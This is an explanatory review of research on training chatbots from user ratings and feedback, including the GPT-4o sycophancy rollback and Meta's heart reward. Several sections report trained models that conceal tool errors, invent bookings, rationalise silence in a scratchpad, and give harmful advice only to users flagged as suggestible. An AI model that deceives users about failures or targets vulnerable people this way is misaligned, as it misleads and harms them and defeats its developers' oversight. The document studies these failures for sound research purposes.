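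The prompts that Williams and colleagues used encouraged both deception and honesty. The assistant was told that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The simulated rater's instructions included the line "The user doesn't like errors." But the assistant was also instructed to give no ticket details unless a successful tool call had supplied them, and in many conversations the error message repeated a warning against false information. Training on ratings led the assistant to disregard these restrictions.

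The model trained to give advice on risky steps also concealed errors in the booking setting, although it had not been trained on bookings. It consistently lied about bookings and earned an average rating of 7.68, nearly as high as the model trained in that setting. The political model showed no such transfer, and its rating of 2.46 was slightly below the untrained model's. The transfer from advice to bookings suggests that a model can learn something broader than a particular lie, but with so few settings it is hard to say what determines whether the behavior spreads.

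When the booking model could reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it stopped inventing bookings and prices but still didn't mention the error. In one example, it wrote in the scratchpad, "Mentioning the error is not helpful," and gave the user's confidence about the trip as the reason. Williams and colleagues call this kind of justification motivated reasoning, and it appeared even though the training had never used a scratchpad.

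The therapy model's reasoning was worse. The researchers gave it a user profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and asked it for advice on taking the drug. The model's reasoning led it to advise against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answers, but reasoning did little to prevent harmful advice in this experiment.

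### When only a few users reward harm

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their addiction, and the others preferred sound advice. The model could see background notes on each user that described gameable users as easily swayed by the chatbot and the others as independent.

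Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one pair of test conversations, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife sent the same message, and only the notes describing his character differed. The model helped the independent version look for the causes of his anger, but told the suggestible version that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

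The ratings show why a developer might be pleased with this model:

| Model | Mean rating from gameable users | Mean rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users would have failed commercially, because all other users strongly disliked it. The model trained on the mixture pleased both groups more than the original did. If 2% of users were gameable, its average rating would be about 7.13, up from 6.74, and only about 0.04 of that gain would come from the gameable users. The harm done to them is therefore almost undetectable in the average rating, and a developer could remove it with very little loss of satisfaction.

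In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text. By this reasoning, a large product would be at risk even if gameable users were very rare. They also report that gameable users received about as much harmful behaviour when they made up 2% of users as at higher proportions. But the ratings suggest that the mixed model satisfied these users less than the model trained only on them did (6.50 against 8.61).

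The model needs a clue to tell gameable users from the others, but the clue can be arbitrary. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned this pattern faster than it had learned to use the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a warning about a gullible user may have made the model more careful at first. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer the difference from the user's next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, because it mistook them for users who would reward harmful advice.

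### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer. The second checks whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

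The booking assistant's overall scores on all three tests were the same after training as before (0.14 and 0.31 for sycophancy, 0.12 for toxicity). Its failure had little to do with what these tests measure. It had learned to misreport something that it could see and the user couldn't, whereas the sycophancy tests measure deference to an opinion the user has stated. A developer could catch the problem by making a tool fail and checking whether the assistant reports it.

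The tests did detect some of the other changes. On the quiz test, the score of the therapy model trained only on gameable users rose from 0.14 to 0.21, and the political model's rose to 0.23. But the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, slightly better than the original model's 0.14. The quiz questions don't include notes about a suggestible user, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

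A reader of the post asked whether the tests would reveal the problem if they included such notes, and one of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse. Including the notes would help only a developer who already knew what to put in them, because a tester who did not suspect the colour red would have no reason to try it.

### How far the results carry

The users in these experiments were language models following instructions, and real people might rate answers differently. Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users don't need to be typical. If a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, the 2% result suggests that a model could learn to identify them. This is a good reply for the therapy setting, since some people surely do want encouragement in a bad habit. But the simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from. Its members rated every conversation,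 and did so consistently, while real users rate few conversations and their moods vary. In the main experiment, the notes also described the simulated users' character.

Williams and colleagues consider testing the idea on real users expensive and ethically doubtful, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage self-destructive behaviour. They point instead to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF could teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a model often has information about the user it is talking to but normally has none about the annotator who will rate it.

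A second objection is that Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. The same harmful behaviour emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to one model. But all four models are far less capable than current systems, and it isn't obvious whether a more capable model would be more or less likely to behave this way, since it could be better at recognising both that encouragement is harmful and which users want it.

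Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, because KTO discovers new behaviour only by random sampling. A cruder method, which imitated the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so the theoretical concern that longer planning horizons encourage manipulation remains unresolved.

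The most serious objection is that the researchers designed the settings to be exploitable. They made the booking tool always fail, made risky steps always turn out to be enjoyable, and instructed the rater to dislike errors. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and they say that measuring how often it happens would require experiments in real use.

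Some of the artificial features matter less than they seem to. Even in a real service, where most bookings succeed, an assistant could learn to conceal only the failures, because it can see when a tool returns an error. The therapy model similarly learned to encourage only some users.

The short conversations matter more, because they end before the user arrives at a restaurant that has no table for them. Real users would find out and might complain. Suppose deceived users could return and change their rating to 1, the lowest score. If concealment is rated roughly 8.28 and honesty 2.91, about 74% of deceived users would have to change their rating before honesty scored equally well. Few products ask people to revise an old rating, and a complaint made in a new conversation may never be linked to the answer that caused it. A developer could remove the incentive to conceal much more easily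 by connecting ratings to the booking records.

These experiments therefore establish a mechanism, but not how often it would occur in a real product. That would depend on how many conversations contain a failure that users can't see, how many of those users leave a rating, and how many discover the truth in time. The researchers fixed all of these quantities in advance. A real developer would also train on much more than ratings, including examples that reward honesty.

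### Training for warmth alone

The harmful policies described so far all came from feedback that favoured harmful or false answers. Other experiments change only a model's manner. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on responses rewritten to sound warmer. They then tested the models on factual questions, medical questions, and prompts involving conspiracy theories and other false claims.

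The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Training the same models to sound colder did not cause a comparable loss, so the extra training was probably not harmful in itself. The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of general ability, so a developer relying on familiar tests could miss the change, as with the booking assistant.

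One plausible explanation for this result is that warmth often goes with reassurance and agreement in human writing, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the others. This can happen because the same parameters produce a model's tone and its content. The simple theory of tuning would not predict the result, since rewarding warmth should favour neither right nor wrong answers if both can be equally warm.

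Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on rewritten examples and collected no user ratings, so their result applies to user feedback only to the extent that users reward warmth. Where users do reward warmth, fact-checking highly rated answers before training on them might not be enough, because training on warm, accurate answers could still make a model less accurate elsewhere.

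## Recorded conversations: what user feedback says about correctness

In the training experiments, researchers chose what the users would say. Logs of real conversations show what people write on their own, and most studies use two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS). WildChat contains conversations, mostly about everyday tasks, that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's, and more of the requests are odd or ill-defined.

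### What users write

Estimates of how often feedback occurs vary widely with the counting method. The figure of just under 4% of ChatGPT conversations comes from an automatic filter and counts whole conversations, including those that end after one answer. Jin and colleagues instead had GPT-4o classify every user message in WildChat. New requests made up 40.4% of the messages and first requests 27.1%. Another 26.5% tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, 4.8% repeated a request unchanged, and only 1.25% were praise.

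The 26.5% is a generous count because it includes people who added a detail they had left out, whether or not the first answer had anything wrong with it. These messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request.

Liu and colleagues, who read conversations by hand, found even more feedback. In 34 conversations from WildChat, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Jin and colleagues, using a classifier, similarly found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were further attempts. Long conversations seem to consist largely of repairs, probably because people who get what they wanted early on leave or change the subject. A developer who trains on feedback therefore gets it mostly from people who kept trying after the first answer didn't work.

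Liu and colleagues sort complaints into four types: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying it is wrong and giving a correction, and asking for clarification. None of these guarantees that the answer contained an error. For example, "Are you sure?" counts as a request for clarification, and people also ask it about correct answers.

Praise is scarce, and it isn't a dependable sign of quality. From "Great job!" alone, a classifier can't tell whether the chatbot answered a demanding question well or complied with a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in a sample they read, some users congratulated the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were also the most poorly written, partly because many were attempts to talk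 the chatbot out of its safety rules. In WildChat they were the best written, perhaps because people were pleased to get a good answer to a demanding question.

Much feedback is vague, for several reasons. Sharma and colleagues quote complaints from the ChatGPT logs such as "The flow is not natural" and "wrong". Some of the people they interviewed knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words, and one said that explaining why an answer is wrong "is hard". Ten of the 16 interviewees complained that chatbots lose track of the goal in long conversations, which makes detailed feedback seem like wasted effort. The five inexperienced users tended to give up, and one hadn't known that giving feedback was possible.

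Checking an answer also takes work. One person reported that out of five papers a chatbot cites, "it makes up one or two". Another held back from giving feedback "because I'm also learning from its response". People who ask a chatbot to teach them something will have trouble correcting it, so a lack of feedback from them doesn't show that the answer was right.

Better software can draw out more feedback. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids, each aimed at one of the obstacles they had identified. Twenty people used both it and ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. Feedback counted as better if it was tied to the goal, specific, clearly worded and sustained over the conversation, all of which can be true of a false correction.

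### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the first answer and the complaint.

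A reward model then compared the two responses. The replacement informed by feedback won only 19% of the LMSYS comparisons when the model scored both against the original request alone, and 48%, still no better than chance, when it was also given the complaint.

Next, they fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both.

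| Model | Source of conversations | MT-Bench, trained without feedback | MT-Bench, trained with feedback | WildBench, trained without feedback | WildBench, trained with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B | WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

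Using the content of the feedback helped on the short questions in three of the four cases and hurt on the long ones in all four. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before Liu and colleagues trained it, so training on the feedback-informed answers left it slightly worse. Training with KTO only on whether the feedback was positive or negative also gave mixed results.

One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest for the lower WildBench scores is that the benchmark's requests already spell out what the user wants. The user who asked for a plot, for example, then wanted a label on the y-axis. If the labelled plot becomes the training answer to the original request, the model learns to add things that nobody has asked for yet. Such additions may be welcome when a request is vague, but they are a failure to follow instructions when it is precise. If this explanation is right, the lower scores mean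 that the model became worse at following precise instructions.

### Planting errors to test the judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree. They argue that feedback helps a great deal and that automatic judges fail to notice. To show this, they needed answers with a known fault, so they made some:

1. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed were right.
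2. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, planted a small error in each answer. It did this in four separate ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping a name or number, and inverting a condition.
3. The same model wrote the complaint that a user might type, such as "Other way around, X causes Y."
4. A reviser rewrote the flawed answer twice, once with the complaint in view and once without. The large reviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B.
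5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions and picked the better one without seeing the complaint.

Human annotators checked 64 of the planted errors and confirmed that 92% had spoiled the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then repeated the revisions and comparisons with 1,000 real complaints from public logs, using only those that a model had classified as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

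| Source of the complaint | Reviser | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the feedback-informed answer when only that answer fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real user | Large | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real user | Small | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

(For the small reviser on planted errors, the paper also gives a lower pair of figures, 42.7% and 77.9%.)

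The results on planted errors are good evidence that true complaints help, even when they are vague. When a user wrote only that the answer was wrong, the large reviser fixed about 3 percentage points more of the errors and the small one about 10 points more. But when the error was a reversed cause and effect, the same feedback lowered the large reviser's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because the reviser looked for the error in the wrong place.

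The judge could detect the errors in these answers in isolation, since it chose the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. But two revisions differ in many other ways, and the reviser made more changes of style when it had no complaint to work on. The judge's mistakes seem to come from rewarding that polish. In a further test, the large reviser polished an answer and then revised it again, either with the complaint or without. In 123 cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, and the judge chose that revision in 34% of them.

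Lack of knowledge contributes too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the large reviser judge the small one's work. It picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error by itself, and 72.2% when it would have needed the user's help. They conclude that users supply information the model doesn't have, and that models therefore undervalue it. A developer who uses a model to filter feedback could lose some of the most useful corrections.

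### What "fixed" means for real complaints

The results for real complaints are weaker evidence about correctness. When an error is planted, the complaint is true by construction, so addressing it means correcting the answer. For real complaints, the checker judges whether the revision did what the user asked, which gives a reviser that has read the request an advantage over one that has to guess it. If a user objects to Canberra as Australia's capital and the reviser changes it to Sydney, the checker may well count the problem as fixed, although it is instructed to look for new errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation here. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that models can act on what real users write, but not how many answers became more accurate.

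The labels themselves are also shaky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people annotate samples by hand to validate the checker's verdicts, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. (Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items belong in one category, so 0.24 doesn't mean that the verdicts were close to random.)

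If the verdicts are unreliable, so is the finding that the judge chose the better answer in only 34% of the cases that feedback should have decided. Across all the real complaints, whether or not feedback made a difference, the judge preferred the large reviser's feedback-informed answer at almost the same rate, 32.5%. Either the judge misses the improvement or many of the cases don't contain one, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. For the small reviser, the figure rises from 35% across all cases to 54% in the cases that feedback should have decided, so there the verdicts do seem to identify a difference the judge can detect.

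Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that an accurate complaint improves an answer and that a preference score can miss the improvement. Liu and colleagues relied entirely on such scores, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback. A biased judge might also explain why feedback appeared to hurt only on WildBench, the harder test, since judges do worst on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

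But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model. Their results leave open whether training on a later request teaches a model to ignore the earlier one, as Liu and colleagues suspect, and a loss of 20 points on WildBench is a lot to attribute to a judge's preference for polished answers. The comparisons also differ, because both of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' revisers started from the flawed answer, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a revision with a fresh attempt by a model that was not given the flawed answer and so couldn't copy its faults. The dispute would be easier to settle with a set of hard questions that have known answers, because scoring them wouldn't require a judge.

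Jin and colleagues ran a related comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B on answers rewritten either using the user's feedback or from scratch. On AlpacaEval, the untrained model scored 20.9, the version trained on rewrites from scratch scored 34.7, and the feedback version scored 35.2. On Arena-Hard, where a model also judges the answers but the prompts are difficult, the scores were 21.3, 50.0 and 51.2. Nearly all of the improvement on these tests therefore came from rewriting and selecting answers rather than from the users' feedback. Feedback made more difference on a test that simulates how a particular WildChat user would rate the answers, where the feedback version had a win rate of 52.0% and the from-scratch version 46.3%.

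### Benchmark scores after training on logs

Kleine Buening and colleagues report the widest set of before-and-after scores for models trained on real conversations. Their curated data came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, about 3% of the total. They dropped conversations with no follow-up message, which left about 14,000, and drew another 14,000 at random from WildChat for comparison. They trained on both sets by self-distillation.

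| Model | Training conversations | AlpacaEval (judge's preference) | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding (judge's preference) | IFEval (instructions followed) | MMLU-Pro (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Curated | 51.9 | 15.5 | 85.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 50.7 | 13.4 | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 9.0 | 81.9 | 58.1 |
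| Qwen3-4B | Curated | 46.1 | 7.8 | 83.2 | 58.0 |

Only the last two columns measure something with a definite right answer. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro has an answer key. The Arena-Hard prompts are about mathematics and code, but the score is GPT-4.1's preference between two answers. The two drops in that column may therefore reflect more mistakes or a style that GPT-4.1 rates lower.

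Accuracy in the stricter sense hardly changed. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, and only the 0.8-point gain from curated conversations stands out. Two models from the Olmo 3 family gained 0.3 points each. The larger Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA stayed level, and its scores on two other tests with answer keys changed by no more than 0.3 points each.

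A judge's preference for Qwen3-4B's responses rose sharply, but the model's knowledge did not improve, a pattern that theory gives reason to worry about. Its knowledge did not decline, though. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models have more trouble interpreting what users write, which would explain why Qwen3-4B did worse on the mathematics and coding prompts.

In a control experiment, training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the chatbot's answers in the same conversations lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2 and halved its AlpacaEval score. Many of the answers came from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Self-distillation on the same answers avoided these drops. One way to find out how much of the benefit came from users' words would be to shuffle their replies between conversations and train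 again.

Jin and colleagues' results need more careful reading because they trained on two kinds of data and tested each with a different kind of measure. The models trained on WildChat conversations improved on every preference measure, none of which uses an answer key. They scored higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and ten people who each compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

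The accuracy gains came from training on simulated complaints about solutions that really were faulty. This training raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 26.3% to 33.1%, and on MMLU-Pro from 44.9% to 50.1%, although all the complaints were about mathematics. Jin and colleagues show that training on real users' conversations made answers more popular, but not that it made the model reason better.

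The gains from real conversations also depended on filtering the rewrites. With the filter, the gains were 23.4 points on the tests of users' preferences and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks, but without it they were only 2.5 and 3.3. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains without filtering to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted what the user had asked for earlier.

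None of these experiments tests what happens when a user's correction is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' design could easily be reversed to test this, with a simulated user insisting on the planted error after seeing o3's original answer, to measure how often the reviser accepts the error. The benchmarks in the training studies can reveal the problem only if many users in the logs shared a false belief that the benchmarks also cover. Researchers also haven't established what share of the complaints in WildChat or LMSYS is true, perhaps the most important missing number in this part of the literature.

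### How users rated conversations that may have misled them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting real users' ratings with whether a conversation misled them. (The lead author is not the Sharma who led the interview study.) The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It used a version of Claude to check about 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user could come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or leave personal decisions and actions to it.

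According to Anthropic's summary, only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these cases, the chatbot often endorsed what the user already suspected, with words like "CONFIRMED", for instance when someone believed they were under surveillance or had a special spiritual status. Many of the beliefs concerned what another person was secretly thinking or feeling. The chatbot seldom invented things outright.

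The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that contained signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or adopted its value judgements. In typical cases, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote something like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

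This fits the theory that people rate an answer by what they believe at the time. The person who sent the message marked the conversation down after seeing what it led to, but nothing similar showed the person who adopted a false belief that it was wrong. Deceived customers in the booking simulations were happy for the same reason.

Part of the contrast may come from how the harms were defined, however. The classifier could detect actual harm only from what users wrote. It took statements such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and people who write that are likely to click thumbs-up. Signs of harmful actions often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to click thumbs-down. This problem affects the finding about potential harm less, because the classifier could identify potential harm from what the chatbot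 wrote.

That finding has other limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who have long personal conversations with a chatbot may like it more, whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, that the subject of the conversation explains the result. But the covariance rule depends on how users would rate a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and a comparison between conversations can't show that. The classifier also judged whether beliefs seemed unfounded without checking them against any record, and many were impossible to check.

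Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm made up a growing share of the rated sample over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause. They suggest one possible cause is that models make fewer obvious mistakes, so users have less to complain about and other kinds of feedback make up more of the total. If so, user feedback could become a poorer guide to correctness as models improve, even if users don't change.

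High ratings for these conversations don't necessarily carry over into a trained model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers with these risks, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one scored highest by an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the rate of risky answers by much. The reward model's scores therefore showed little of the preference for risky answers that the thumbs-up data suggest, but selecting by those scores did little to reduce such answers.

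## Live products trained on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and the code editor company Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a released product on users' reactions. They mostly measured whether users liked the new version and published very little about whether its answers were correct.

### Hearts at Meta

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because they were associated with users returning. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and someone who already likes a chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to return.

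Because hearts are rare, the researchers trained their reward model on a million messages chosen so that a tenth had hearts. The model predicted whether a user would give a heart, based on the chatbot's message and up to ten earlier turns. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in live tests.

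Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Each used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and was trained on the highest-scoring one, under a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness score did not affect which answer was chosen on the prompts scored for hearts. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million live prompts.

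| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 in one case and 128 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The larger rise is much less likely to be due to chance.

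The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Han and colleagues report that it fell by 4% and 16%, but the score has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it mean little. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

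Han and colleagues attribute the loss to competition between the rewards. Helpfulness had 70% of the total weight in the version without hearts, but 64% and 54% in the other two. The researchers found that hearts generally rose with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model sometimes scored valid refusals too low.

### Why farewells earned hearts

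The hearts that users leave at the end of a conversation are easy to misread. A user who got what they wanted says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user reacts to the goodbye with a heart, probably instead of sending another reply. The user's satisfaction may have come from earlier messages.

The reward model had little chance of learning the difference. Its training data contained only one answer at each point in a conversation, so it couldn't compare a goodbye with another reply to the same user. Han and colleagues knew of this problem and used a public set of paired comparisons to test its effect. They randomly kept one answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. This model ranked pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on intact pairs.

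That test was easier than the real task. They kept answers at random, so the conversation before an answer didn't help predict its label. In live use, the earlier conversation contains many clues to the label, such as the user having just said goodbye.

In training, the chatbot then learned to act on this association. In one comparison, a user greeted the chatbot and a tuned version replied, "It was nice chatting with you", and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the original asked an unhappy user what was on their mind, while the tuned version offered a list of resources and asked nothing more. The repeated goodbyes occurred mostly when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the version with the lower weight on hearts, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled. Like the more strongly tuned version, it asked about half as many follow-up questions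 as the original.

Farewells explain little of the rise in hearts, however. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as the average message, two more such messages in every hundred would raise the total by only about 2%, but the total rose by 28%. Most of the gain seems to have come from tone. The tuned versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their replies hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may simply want a warmer manner.

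### What hearts reveal about facts

Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone or style, because it was so poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. They give no figure for how poor it was.

If the scores were unrelated to factual accuracy, the covariance between hearts and accuracy would be zero, and training on hearts would have no direct effect on accuracy. It could still lower accuracy indirectly, because the helpfulness reward, which covers reasoning and following instructions, had a smaller share of the weight. The warmer tone might also increase errors, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth alone.

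The live test can't show whether either of these happened, because it measured reactions and not accuracy. The helpfulness score doesn't measure accuracy either, since it predicts what annotators would prefer. Meta could have checked fairly easily by having each version answer some 2,000 factual questions and comparing the answers with references. A test of that size would probably have detected a change in accuracy of about four percentage points.

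### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025. According to the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, dated 2 May, the company began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users had the old version back but paying subscribers did not yet.

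In the shorter account, published that same week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the more detailed account of 2 May, it explained that it trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations). OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

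Invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward and 0.30 lower on the thumbs reward. If thumbs get 30% of the total weight, the honest answer still leads, but by only 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.05. Suppose also that a different change, perhaps to memory, adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's total reward. That change alone would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.12, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.03.

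In this example, a developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, and OpenAI says that each of its changes "had looked beneficial individually". The example also shows why it is hard to say how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. Removing either change would have restored the honest answer's lead, so there is no single correct way to divide responsibility between them. OpenAI could have retrained the model without the thumbs reward and compared the two versions, but neither account includes such a comparison or the weights.

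*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the resulting article, puts more of the blame on user feedback than OpenAI had. It reports that the teams who examined the update found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

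But they also report that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was itself sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as an addition in the April update, so that reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though user feedback may have entered earlier models in other ways. The company kept the March version as the default to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding, which suggests that a model can improve on measurable tasks while becoming more sycophantic.

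### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which include mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. No test that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

The warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some of its expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that it set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In both,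 managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and they released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

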